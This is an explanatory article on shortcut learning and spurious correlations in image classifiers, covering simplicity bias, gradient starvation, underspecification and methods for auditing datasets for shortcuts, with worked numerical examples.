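# Shortcut learning in image classifiers and the detection of ambiguous inputs under distribution shift

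## What shortcuts and ambiguous inputs are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", or "tumour" or "healthy tissue". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their classification rules by hand. Instead, engineers collect correctly labelled pictures, called the source data, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The engineers usually know how often the resulting rule is right, but they don't know which features of the pixels it uses to choose a label.

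The classifier then predicts labels for other images, the target data, most of which arrive without labels. If the source and target data differ systematically (another camera, another hospital, another season), there is a distribution shift between them. Any property of an image that helps to predict the label is a cue, and a cue that predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target data is a shortcut. Many shifts are harmless, but they cause problems when the classifier depends on a shortcut.

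Suppose a classifier must tell mugs from bowls, and every mug in the source data was photographed in bright light and every bowl in dim light. Two rules would classify these photographs with 100% accuracy. One uses shape and labels tall objects with handles as mugs, while the other averages the pixel values and labels every bright picture as a mug. Of 1,000 target images, 100 show dimly lit mugs or brightly lit bowls.

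| Target images | Number | Brightness rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright mugs and dim bowls | 900 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Dim mugs and bright bowls | 100 | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| All | 1,000 | 90% correct | 100% correct |

The brightness rule's mistakes all fall on the same 100 images, where it does worse than random guessing. Its 90% overall accuracy doesn't distinguish this pattern from mistakes scattered across the whole set. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut value the classifier handles worst, which is 0% for the brightness rule. The mix rate is the share of target images on which the two rules conflict, in this case 10%.

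The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, in which engineers set aside a random part of the source data, train the classifier on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. This catches a network that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned the brightness rule, because the held-out pictures are also bright mugs and dim bowls, and both rules give the same label for each one. A bigger test helps only if some source photographs break the pairing of light and object. If a fraction $p$ of them do, a held-out set of $n$ images contains no exception with probability $(1-p)^n$. With one exception per thousand photographs and 1,000 held-out images, that is about 37%. With no exceptions, it is 100% for any $n$.

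### The tank story

In a common version of the best-known story about this failure, the US Army wants a neural network that finds camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of them, and it classifies the other half perfectly. It then does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. Eventually somebody notices that the photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had passed the held-out test by detecting the weather.

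The story of a neural network that was trained to detect tanks but learned an irrelevant cue in the photographs is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects printed versions back to 1992 and finds that they disagree on almost every detail, including the decade, the country, and whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood. The cue is the clouds in some versions and the angle of the shadows in others, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told of two rolls of film that had been developed to different darkness. No version can be traced to a primary source. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" when they printed it in 1992, but a near-identical passage in Hubert's book of the same year omits the word. Jeff Kaufman, in his post *Detecting Tanks*, thought he had found the data behind the original study, but had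 to rule it out because the story was already in print in 1992.

The story may have some basis in fact. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and remarked that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. There is no record that anyone confirmed this. The essay's guess is that the talk was about an Army project at the Philco Corporation. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes that project's two-level statistical procedure for detecting targets in aerial photographs and mentions no such failure. A 1962 report from the same group describes a filtering step that removes absolute brightness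 from the image, so if the guess is right, the system was unlikely to have made this mistake.

The essay goes further, arguing that the tale exaggerates the danger. Engineers now routinely brighten and darken training images at random, and they usually start from a network already trained on a large and varied collection, so training would be unlikely to produce a pure brightness detector. This seems right for brightness, and a mug classifier trained this way would probably avoid the trap above. But random brightening works only because somebody thought of brightness beforehand, and it doesn't stop a classifier from relying on a background that always appears with the object.

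### What counts as a shortcut

Backgrounds are where the better-documented cases lie. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collect many of them, including networks that recognise cows on grass and fail on cows at the beach, and a green hillside without any animal that a network captioned as a herd of grazing sheep. (Their medical example is a pneumonia detector that relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the X-ray.)

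Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by narrowing down the set of all rules that map images to labels. Most of these rules are useless, but some fit the training images. Some of those also do well on held-out images from the same distribution. Fewer still, including the intended solution, also work on images that differ systematically from the source data in ways that wouldn't trouble a person. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails on the systematically different images. They call the cue behind it a shortcut feature, so the brightness rule is the shortcut and brightness is its feature. Other authors use "shortcut" for the cue itself, but the difference matters little.

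They also built a small demonstration. The task was to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and in the training set the stars always stood at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve it: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network scored well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the objects to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position. (Why training settles on one such cue over another is a separate question.)

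Nothing in the stars-and-moons data marks shape as the right answer. In the formal definition of shortcuts given in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), the people who set a task decide which features are relevant. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The paper's running example is Waterbirds, a standard test set in which the classifier must separate waterbirds from landbirds and the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. The background is spurious if the user wants to know the kind of bird, but the plumage would be spurious if the user wanted to know the habitat, even if the pictures were the same.

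Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of these correlations. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so that correlation is world-induced. The correlation between mugs and bright light is sampling-induced, because it came from the way one photographer worked and exists nowhere else. A sampling-induced correlation should disappear when someone else takes the photographs, whereas a world-induced one should persist in most target data and fail only in rare cases, such as a duck in a car park. World-induced correlations are therefore easier to overlook, because the average score stays high.

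### Underspecification

The mug photographs are underspecified, meaning that several different rules fit them equally well. The term came into wide use with *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to the whole training pipeline. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. The predictor it returns then depends on choices that nobody meant to matter, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

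D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. In the standard model, infections at first grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A $\beta$ of 0.5 with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a $\beta$ of 0.4 with ten. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well but lead to different predictions later. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

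Image classifiers behave in a similar way. The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Every copy's accuracy on held-out images was 75.9%, give or take about a tenth of a point. Their accuracies differed more on stress tests, which use images shifted in some specific way. In a genomics experiment, the team built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that did about equally well on held-out data from British participants. The predictors' scores on that group were only weakly related to their scores on non-British participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

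D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from an older diagnosis, which they call structural failure. Suppose many of the mugs in the source data had their handles turned away, so that shape alone was often not enough to determine the label. Brightness would then add information, and the most accurate rule on the source data would have to use it. Retraining would produce the same defect every time. In the original mug example, brightness adds nothing that shape does not already supply, so a good rule exists, but training may fail to return it. The distinction matters for any method that looks for the good rule among those that fit the source data, because under structural failure the good rule may not fit well enough to be among them.

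Lee, Yao and Finn (2023), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give that collection of rules a precise form. Let $F$ be all the rules a given network can express, and let $L_p(f)$ be the expected error of rule $f$ on data from distribution $p$. The ε-optimal set is

$$F_\varepsilon = \{ f \in F : L_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

When $p$ is the source distribution and ε is small, this is the set of all explanations of the source data (papers usually call them hypotheses). Statisticians call a closely related set a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. The brightness rule and the shape rule both belong to the set even when ε = 0. The choice of network also affects which explanations are in the set, because it fixes $F$. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have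 learned the position shortcut in their stars-and-moons task.

The definition also shows why held-out source data cannot separate the members. If error means the share of wrong labels, two rules that disagree on an image cannot both be right about it. Each is wrong on at most a share ε of source images, so they can disagree on at most 2ε of them, or 2% if each has 1% error. There is no such limit on target data, so Lee and colleagues compare rules there. They treat two rules as the same if they give identical labels to every image in an unlabelled target set. For example, a rule that looks for handles and a rule that measures height might agree on all 1,000 target images and so count as the same rule, while the brightness rule differs from both on 100 images and counts as a separate one. This reduces an unmanageable set of functions to a finite set of label lists.

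### Complete and partial correlation

In the mug example the correlation is complete, meaning that the shortcut agrees with the label on every source image. Most real collections have exceptions, which makes the correlation partial. If 10 of 1,000 source photographs showed dim mugs or bright bowls, the brightness rule would score 99% and the shape rule 100%. This one-point difference is weak evidence for the shape rule, and at ε = 1% both rules are still in the set. A large network can also keep the brightness rule and memorise the ten exceptions. Steinmann and colleagues mention this tendency as one reason models learn shortcuts.

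A correlation can be spurious even when it is perfect, according to Steinmann and colleagues. In the mug example, brightness predicts the label without error but has nothing to do with what a mug is.

Complete correlation is the harder case because methods that give more weight to exceptions have none to use. Lee and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds for this case by deleting every source image in which the bird and background did not match. They also ran a test with an adjustable correlation, in which each input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the source data a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, while in the target data the pairing was random. Under complete correlation, standard training (which minimises the average error on the source data) did no better than guessing, and neither did two methods designed for partial correlations. A rule that reads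 only the digit would be expected to score at chance, since the digit matches the vehicle half the time in the target data. Allowing more mismatched pairs into the source data brought the problem closer to an ordinary one with no shift. The setting that controls this, which they call the mix ratio, describes the source data and is different from the mix rate of the target images.

### Conflicting, unclear and unfamiliar inputs

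A sharp photograph of a mug in dim light is a conflicting input because explanations that fit the source data, one based on brightness and another on shape, give it different labels. A person who knows that shape is what counts can label it easily. The only uncertainty is which rule to apply, and the photograph's true label would resolve it. Lee and colleagues make the same point with a cow in the desert, which a classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds would label differently.

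A photograph so blurred that a handle could be a smudge is an unclear input. Knowing the right rule doesn't help, because the picture lacks the information needed to apply it. If the picture is bright, the brightness rule will still label it a mug without any sign of difficulty. Conflicting and unclear inputs are both ambiguous, so if a system reports only "uncertain", its user has to find out whether the input is conflicting and needs a label, or unclear and needs a better photograph.

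Ambiguity is also different from unfamiliarity, though the two are easy to confuse. An ink drawing of a mug on white paper is unfamiliar because it is unlike anything in the source data, but it is bright and mug-shaped, so both rules label it correctly. A drawing of a bowl on the same paper is also unfamiliar, and the two rules conflict on it. The dim mug is hardly unfamiliar, since the source data contain many dim pictures and many mugs, and only the combination is new. Unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably lower a network's certainty. Geirhos and colleagues reproduce an abstract pattern, nothing like a photograph of an instrument, that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty.

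## Why training settles on the easiest cue

The brightness rule and the shape rule both fit the source photographs of mugs perfectly, yet training tends to produce a classifier that relies mostly on brightness. This happens because of how training changes the classifier's weights, and we can see it in a classifier with only two weights.

### A classifier with two weights

Give each photograph two numbers. Brightness is $x_b = 3$ for a bright picture and $-3$ for a dim one, and shape is $x_s = 1$ for a mug and $-1$ for a bowl. Brightness gets the larger numbers because it changes almost every pixel, while a handle changes only a few. A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results into a score,

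$$s = w_b x_b + w_s x_s,$$

which it turns into a probability of "mug", $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of 0 means 50%, a large positive score means almost certainly a mug, and a large negative score means almost certainly a bowl.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For an image with label $y$ (+1 for a mug, −1 for a bowl) whose correct label currently has probability $p$, the steps are

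$$\Delta w_b = \eta\,(1-p)\,y x_b, \qquad \Delta w_s = \eta\,(1-p)\,y x_s,$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. For a bright mug, $y x_b = 3$ and $y x_s = 1$. For a dim bowl $y$, $x_b$ and $x_s$ are all negative, so the products are again 3 and 1. Every source image therefore moves the brightness weight three times as far as the shape weight, and the weights stay in the ratio 3:1 however long training lasts.

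Brightness dominates the score even more than it dominates the weights, because the larger weight also multiplies the larger number. If the weights are $3c$ and $c$, brightness contributes $9c$ to the score of a bright mug and shape contributes $c$, so brightness supplies nine tenths. Suppose training continues until the bright mug's score reaches 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, and a dim mug gets a score of $-4.5 + 0.5 = -4$. The classifier wrongly labels it a bowl with probability 0.982, almost as high as its confidence on the images it labeled correctly. More training increases its confidence in the wrong label.

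| Score of a bright mug | $w_b$ | $w_s$ | Score of a dim mug | Probability of "bowl" for the dim mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | −8 | 0.9997 |

The steps also shrink with the factor $(1-p)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 when the score reaches 5, making them about 75 times smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score reaches 5 after about 150 steps. If the photographer had used the same light for everything, brightness would have carried no information ($x_b = 0$), and the same 150 steps would have raised the shape weight to about 2.6 instead of 0.5. The model learns early to classify the source images correctly by brightness, which removes most of the error that would have increased the shape weight.

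A few exceptions in the source data would change the outcome. Suppose 1% of the photographs show dim mugs or bright bowls. Each exception pushes the shape weight up and the brightness weight down. Under complete correlation, no image pushes the brightness weight down. The exceptions are too few to matter at first, but $(1-p)$ soon becomes tiny for the other 99% while it is still large for the exceptions. The brightness weight stops growing when the upward and downward pushes on it balance, in the long run near $\tfrac{1}{6}\ln 99 \approx 0.77$. The shape weight keeps growing because every image pushes it up, and eventually the model classifies the dim mugs correctly.

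### Simplicity bias

In experiments, neural networks often rely on the easiest cue, even when they have millions of weights and could combine the cues in many other ways. The tendency of standard training to produce simple rules is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) showed how extreme it can be.

They built MNIST-CIFAR, the dataset on which Lee and colleagues later tested DivDis, their method for training classifiers that disagree. Each picture stacks a digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, with zeros joined to cars and ones to trucks. There are 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 64 pixels high and 32 wide. Either half is enough to work out the label, but a zero is much easier to tell from a one than a car is from a truck.

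Shah and colleagues tested which half a trained network relied on by randomising one half at a time. For example, they kept the digit and replaced the photograph with one from a randomly chosen picture of either class. If the network's outputs stay the same, they don't depend on the photograph. Four standard architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) all reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photographs left even their raw scores essentially unchanged, whereas randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet the photographs could be learned, since GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that half alone.

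That figure also shows that the photographs were in practice a slightly worse cue than the digits, so the comparison wasn't quite even. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by making the simple cue the less accurate one. The inputs were lists of 50 numbers. One number separated the classes with a single cut but could give only 95% accuracy. Each of the others could give 100%, but its values fell into seven alternating bands, so using it took several cuts. Even after a search over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings, small networks trained on these lists scored about 95%, and randomisation showed that they had used only the simple, noisy number. An ensemble of several independently trained networks also relied on that number alone. When the team removed it, the small networks reached 100% with the same amount of data.

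All of this evidence comes from artificial data, because nobody has a general definition of a "feature" that would make simplicity measurable in ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias for networks with a single hidden layer and shows that they have it.

Recent work disputes the strongest reading of the MNIST-CIFAR result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral analysis to the same task, ranking a network's components and treating the top ones as its most important features. It finds that networks generally do pick up information from the photographs. Both findings could be right, because randomisation tests the network's output, and information about the car could be present inside the network without affecting the label. *On Measuring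 Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) is partly consistent with this explanation. In the image networks it examines, the earlier blocks of layers account for most of the encoding of the shortcut, and the later blocks for most of the forgetting of the intended cue. No single layer is responsible, and the pattern varies with the dataset and the architecture.

### Gradient starvation

The shrinking factor $(1-p)$ has a counterpart in real networks. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of the rarer ones, and named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

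They consider very wide networks, whose outputs $\hat{y}$ are approximately a linear function of the weights $\theta$, so that $\hat{y} = \Phi_0\theta$ for a fixed matrix $\Phi_0$. Let $Y$ be the diagonal matrix of the labels, each +1 or −1. A singular value decomposition, $Y\Phi_0 = USV^{\top}$, splits what the network can learn into separate directions, which the paper calls features. The strength of feature $j$ is the singular value $s_j$, and the network's response to it is $z_j$, where $z = U^{\top}Y\hat{y}$. Write $z_j^*$ for the response at the end of training. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

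$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens under cross-entropy training with a small penalty on large weights, when feature 1 is the stronger and the training examples mix the two features slightly.

The two-weight classifier behaves similarly. If brightness is ±6 instead of ±3, then by the time the score reaches 5 the shape weight is only 0.14, down from 0.5. (The parallel is loose, because the two cues in the mug photographs never vary separately and so form a single feature in this decomposition.)

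Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting brought back the curved boundary.

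If confident scores on easy examples stop further learning, penalizing large scores should allow the weaker cues to develop. The team tested this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one on large scores. They trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photos of celebrity faces, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Standard training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the group with the lowest accuracy. The new penalty raised the lowest group accuracy to 83.2% and reduced overall accuracy to 91.6%. This supports the theory, although the version of the penalty used for faces had four settings to tune.

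Another of their tests used coloured digits, where the colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. Relying on colour made statistical sense under standard training, because colour matched 80–90% of the training labels, while deliberate label noise limited shape to 75%. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. On blank images that had only a colour, networks trained either way got just 9.4% right, so the colour cue was still there with the penalty. The penalty had made the network less certain about colour, which allowed shape to outweigh it.

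### Which cues are easy

Saying that a network learns the "easiest cue" explains little unless ease can be measured independently of which cue the network ends up using. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a measure. Its images showed simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training set, each of these properties completely determined the label. The properties predicted different labels only in the test images. For instance, a small blue triangle would get one label if the network used size, another if it used shape and a third if it used colour.

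The networks relied mainly on colour, even though all the cues were equally predictive of the label. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer (which divides a picture into patches and relates each patch to all the others) classified by colour almost 100% of the time. Their accuracy on the other cues was one in three, the chance level for three labels. A small convolutional network, ResNet20, also favoured colour but made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking was much the same over ten random starts, and when colour was no longer useful, the networks relied on scale instead.

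Scimeca and colleagues measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour needed 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order in which ResNet20 used the cues.

They explain the match by the number of weight settings that produce each rule. For a network with randomly chosen weights, theory limits the probability of getting a particular rule $f$ to roughly $2^{-aK(f)+b}$, where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of the rule and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Simple rules therefore take up far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. The colour rule and the orientation rule both belong to the ε-optimal set, but many more weight settings produce the colour rule. When they started training near an orientation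 solution but not exactly at it, the network drifted back to colour.

This explanation depends on how common each kind of solution is, whereas gradient starvation depends on the path that training takes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the dispute and cites evidence that untrained networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions because of activation functions such as ReLU (which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero). The two-weight classifier shows that the path alone can be enough, since it favours brightness even though solutions that use brightness are no more common. In a real network both effects probably contribute.

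The cues in these drawings were equally reliable, but in practice an easy cue often appears alongside a more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, each cue is a number drawn from a bell curve centred at $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, so a larger $\mu$ means a more predictive cue. Multiplying the cue by a factor $a$ makes it more available without making it more predictive. Since some reliance on a partly predictive shortcut is reasonable, they compare each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the less predictive cue was amplified enough, networks relied on it more than on the more predictive one, and deeper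 networks did so more strongly.

For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, their theory implies, after some approximations, that the network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product $a\mu$. If a brightness cue has three times the amplification of shape and a predictivity of 70%, then by their formula linking $\mu$ to predictivity, shape would need a predictivity above 94% to have the greater influence.

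Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased in this respect. This is consistent with the two-weight classifier, which is linear too, because the theorem only tests whether rescaling a cue slightly would change the pattern of the predictions, and the linear network in the theory can produce only one pattern. That pattern still weights the inputs in proportion to $a\mu$, which for two equally predictive cues amplified by 3 and 1 is again 3:1. Linear networks were relatively unbiased in their experiments, but the classes there overlapped. On overlapping data, logistic training has a single best solution, which compensates for the scale of each cue. Under complete correlation there is no such solution, so the learned weights depend on the starting point and the path of training.

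In images, a cue's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. They then trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99% predictive of the label while varying how predictive the background was. The network relied on the background much more than the statistically best classifier would. Enlarging the bird, cutting out patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

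*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports on networks trained on images in which texture determines the class. The networks learn from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth variations across the image), although fine detail predicts the label better.

Ease doesn't explain every shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues cite work in which models learned a shortcut that was no easier than the intended cue, and cases where the relevant features were noisier than the spurious ones.

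### Architecture, learning rate and pretraining

If availability depends on the network as well as the image, different designs should rely on shortcuts to different degrees. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers on four standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added a white patch of 4×4 pixels to every training image, at a position that depended on the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patches and much worse on images without them. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least.

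This agrees with Scimeca and colleagues, whose convolutional network was also the least extreme. But convolutional networks don't resist shortcuts in general. The cue in Suhail and Sethi's test was a position, which is hard for convolutional networks to use, as in the stars-and-moons task. Position was irrelevant in Shah and colleagues' test, and their convolutional networks relied completely on the digits. Modern architectures are also hard to compare because the models differ in how much pretraining they had. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore examines whether a cue's precision predicts reliance on it within each family of models, and doesn't try to name a best architecture.

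Findings on the learning rate conflict. Suhail and Sethi found that high learning rates increased reliance on the patch in all three designs. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found the opposite across a range of datasets, models and optimisers. The most likely reason is that the two teams used different kinds of correlation. Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to training images that contradict the shortcut. In their account, a network trained at a high learning rate misclassifies these images with high confidence, which produces large corrections. Suhail and Sethi's patches matched the class on every training image, so their training data contained no such images. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying the share of contradicting images and the learning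 rate together.

The same difference may explain a disagreement about long training. Suhail and Sethi found that reliance on the patch increased during training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that long training can instead reduce reliance on a shortcut. Once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the images that follow it contribute little to the gradient, and the few exceptions can then overcome the simplicity bias if the model is sufficiently capable. The two-weight classifier can show either effect, depending on whether there are exceptions.

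Studies also disagree about whether the choice of optimiser affects shortcut learning. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. On artificial clusters of points, gradient descent produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a curved one closer to the best possible. Adam also did better on several datasets with spurious correlations. But switching to Adam made no difference in the demonstration by Pezeshki and colleagues, and Scimeca and colleagues used Adam to train the feedforward network that followed colour almost perfectly. Adam may reduce shortcut learning, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

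Pretraining changes the weights that training starts from. Suppose earlier training on other objects has left the two-weight classifier with a shape weight of 3 and a brightness weight of 0. When training on the mug photographs brings the score to 5, the weights are 3.2 and 0.6. A dim mug then gets a score of $3.2 - 1.8 = 1.4$, so the classifier labels it correctly, with a probability of 0.80. Further training removes this advantage because each step still increases the brightness weight more than the shape weight. Once the score on source images passes 6.75, the classifier labels the dim mug a "bowl" again.

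*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tests pretraining using pictures of dogs and cats whose colour is spuriously correlated with the label. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch depended mainly on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet depended more on the animal. This is a favourable case for pretraining, because ImageNet contains many dogs and cats and the pretrained network therefore had the useful features from the start. Hermann and colleagues found that background still influenced ImageNet-pretrained networks on Waterbirds.

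### When a preference for simple rules helps

Large networks can memorise random labels, so without some preference for simple rules, it would be hard to explain why they perform well on new images. Many researchers therefore regard simplicity bias as a benefit. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that this argument also applies to gradient starvation. If the dominant cue also works on the target data, starving weaker cues prevents the network from learning coincidences in the training set.

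A bias towards simple cues is useful as long as the cue still predicts the label. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) provides evidence from ordinary photographs. It identifies classes that networks can recognise from a small subset of an image's frequencies. Networks did better on these shortcut classes than on the others in the standard ImageNet test, a newer version of it and a version with corrupted images. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, they mostly did worse on the shortcut classes.

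*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when a network should move on to a more complex cue. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits that state the rule and the bits that record its errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brightness rule takes 100 bits, the shape rule takes 1,000, and brightness is wrong on 1% of the images. Recording those errors takes about 0.08 bits per image, so the shape rule gives the shorter description above roughly 11,000 images. In experiments on partly artificial data, neural networks moved from simple to complex cues in the order the theory predicts. But if brightness always predicts the label in the source data, it has no errors to record, and in this theory the shape rule would never give the shorter description,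 however much source data is added.

The bias can also do harm without a distribution shift. The noisy number used by Shah and colleagues lowered their networks' accuracy by five points on data from the same distribution. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes how simplicity bias alone can widen the accuracy gap between groups when one is harder to learn, even if the training data are balanced between the groups and contain no obvious shortcut.

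## Checking for shortcuts and choosing a remedy

Engineers can look for shortcuts in the source data before training, which takes little more than counting. Finding out whether a trained classifier uses a shortcut takes more work, and so does removing one.

### Cross-tabulating the labels

For the mug photographs, an engineer would note each picture's label and whether it is bright or dim, then count the combinations.

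| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 500 | 0 |
| Bowls | 0 | 500 |

The two zeros mean the correlation is complete. The same table works for the camera, clinic, date or background, if these were recorded. Sometimes the imbalance is obvious. In the skin photographs used in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026), 50% of the benign lesions appear with a coloured bandage, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do.

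When an image property has many values, Cramér's V measures its association with the object classes on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, computed it for the settings of JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. It was 0.047 in the usual 1,000-class ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. They also looked at about 40 million captioned web images whose files still listed the camera settings, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures about football had longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. These correlations are unintentional and arise because photographers use different settings for different subjects.

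A table covers only the properties that somebody recorded, and it doesn't show whether those properties are visible in the images. If one clerk had filed all the photographs of mugs and another all the photographs of bowls, the clerk's name would predict the label perfectly but do no harm, because no network could infer the name from a photograph.

### Training a classifier on the properties alone

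Several properties that are each weakly associated with the label can together predict it well. To check for this, the engineer trains a simple classifier using only the recorded properties, not the images. Its accuracy is a baseline for the image classifier. For the mugs, a classifier using brightness alone would be 100% accurate, so no image classifier could beat the baseline.

Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues made this kind of comparison for cancer in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. They studied networks that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tumour tissue. Identifying these biomarkers normally requires a molecular test. Their baseline was the tumour's grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks.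 The University of Warwick's announcement, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), reports that the networks scored just over 80% on certain tasks, compared with around 75% for grade alone. This gap of about five points makes the networks' accuracy much less impressive, but it doesn't prove that they relied on grade, since two predictors can reach similar scores in different ways.

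The opposite experiment is to predict the property from the picture. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, combines the two. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, give each recorded property $A$ a utility and a detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the property and the label $Y$,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

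where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid A)$ is what remains of it once the property is known. They also adjust it for chance and for the number of categories. Brightness in the mug photographs would have a utility of 1, the maximum.

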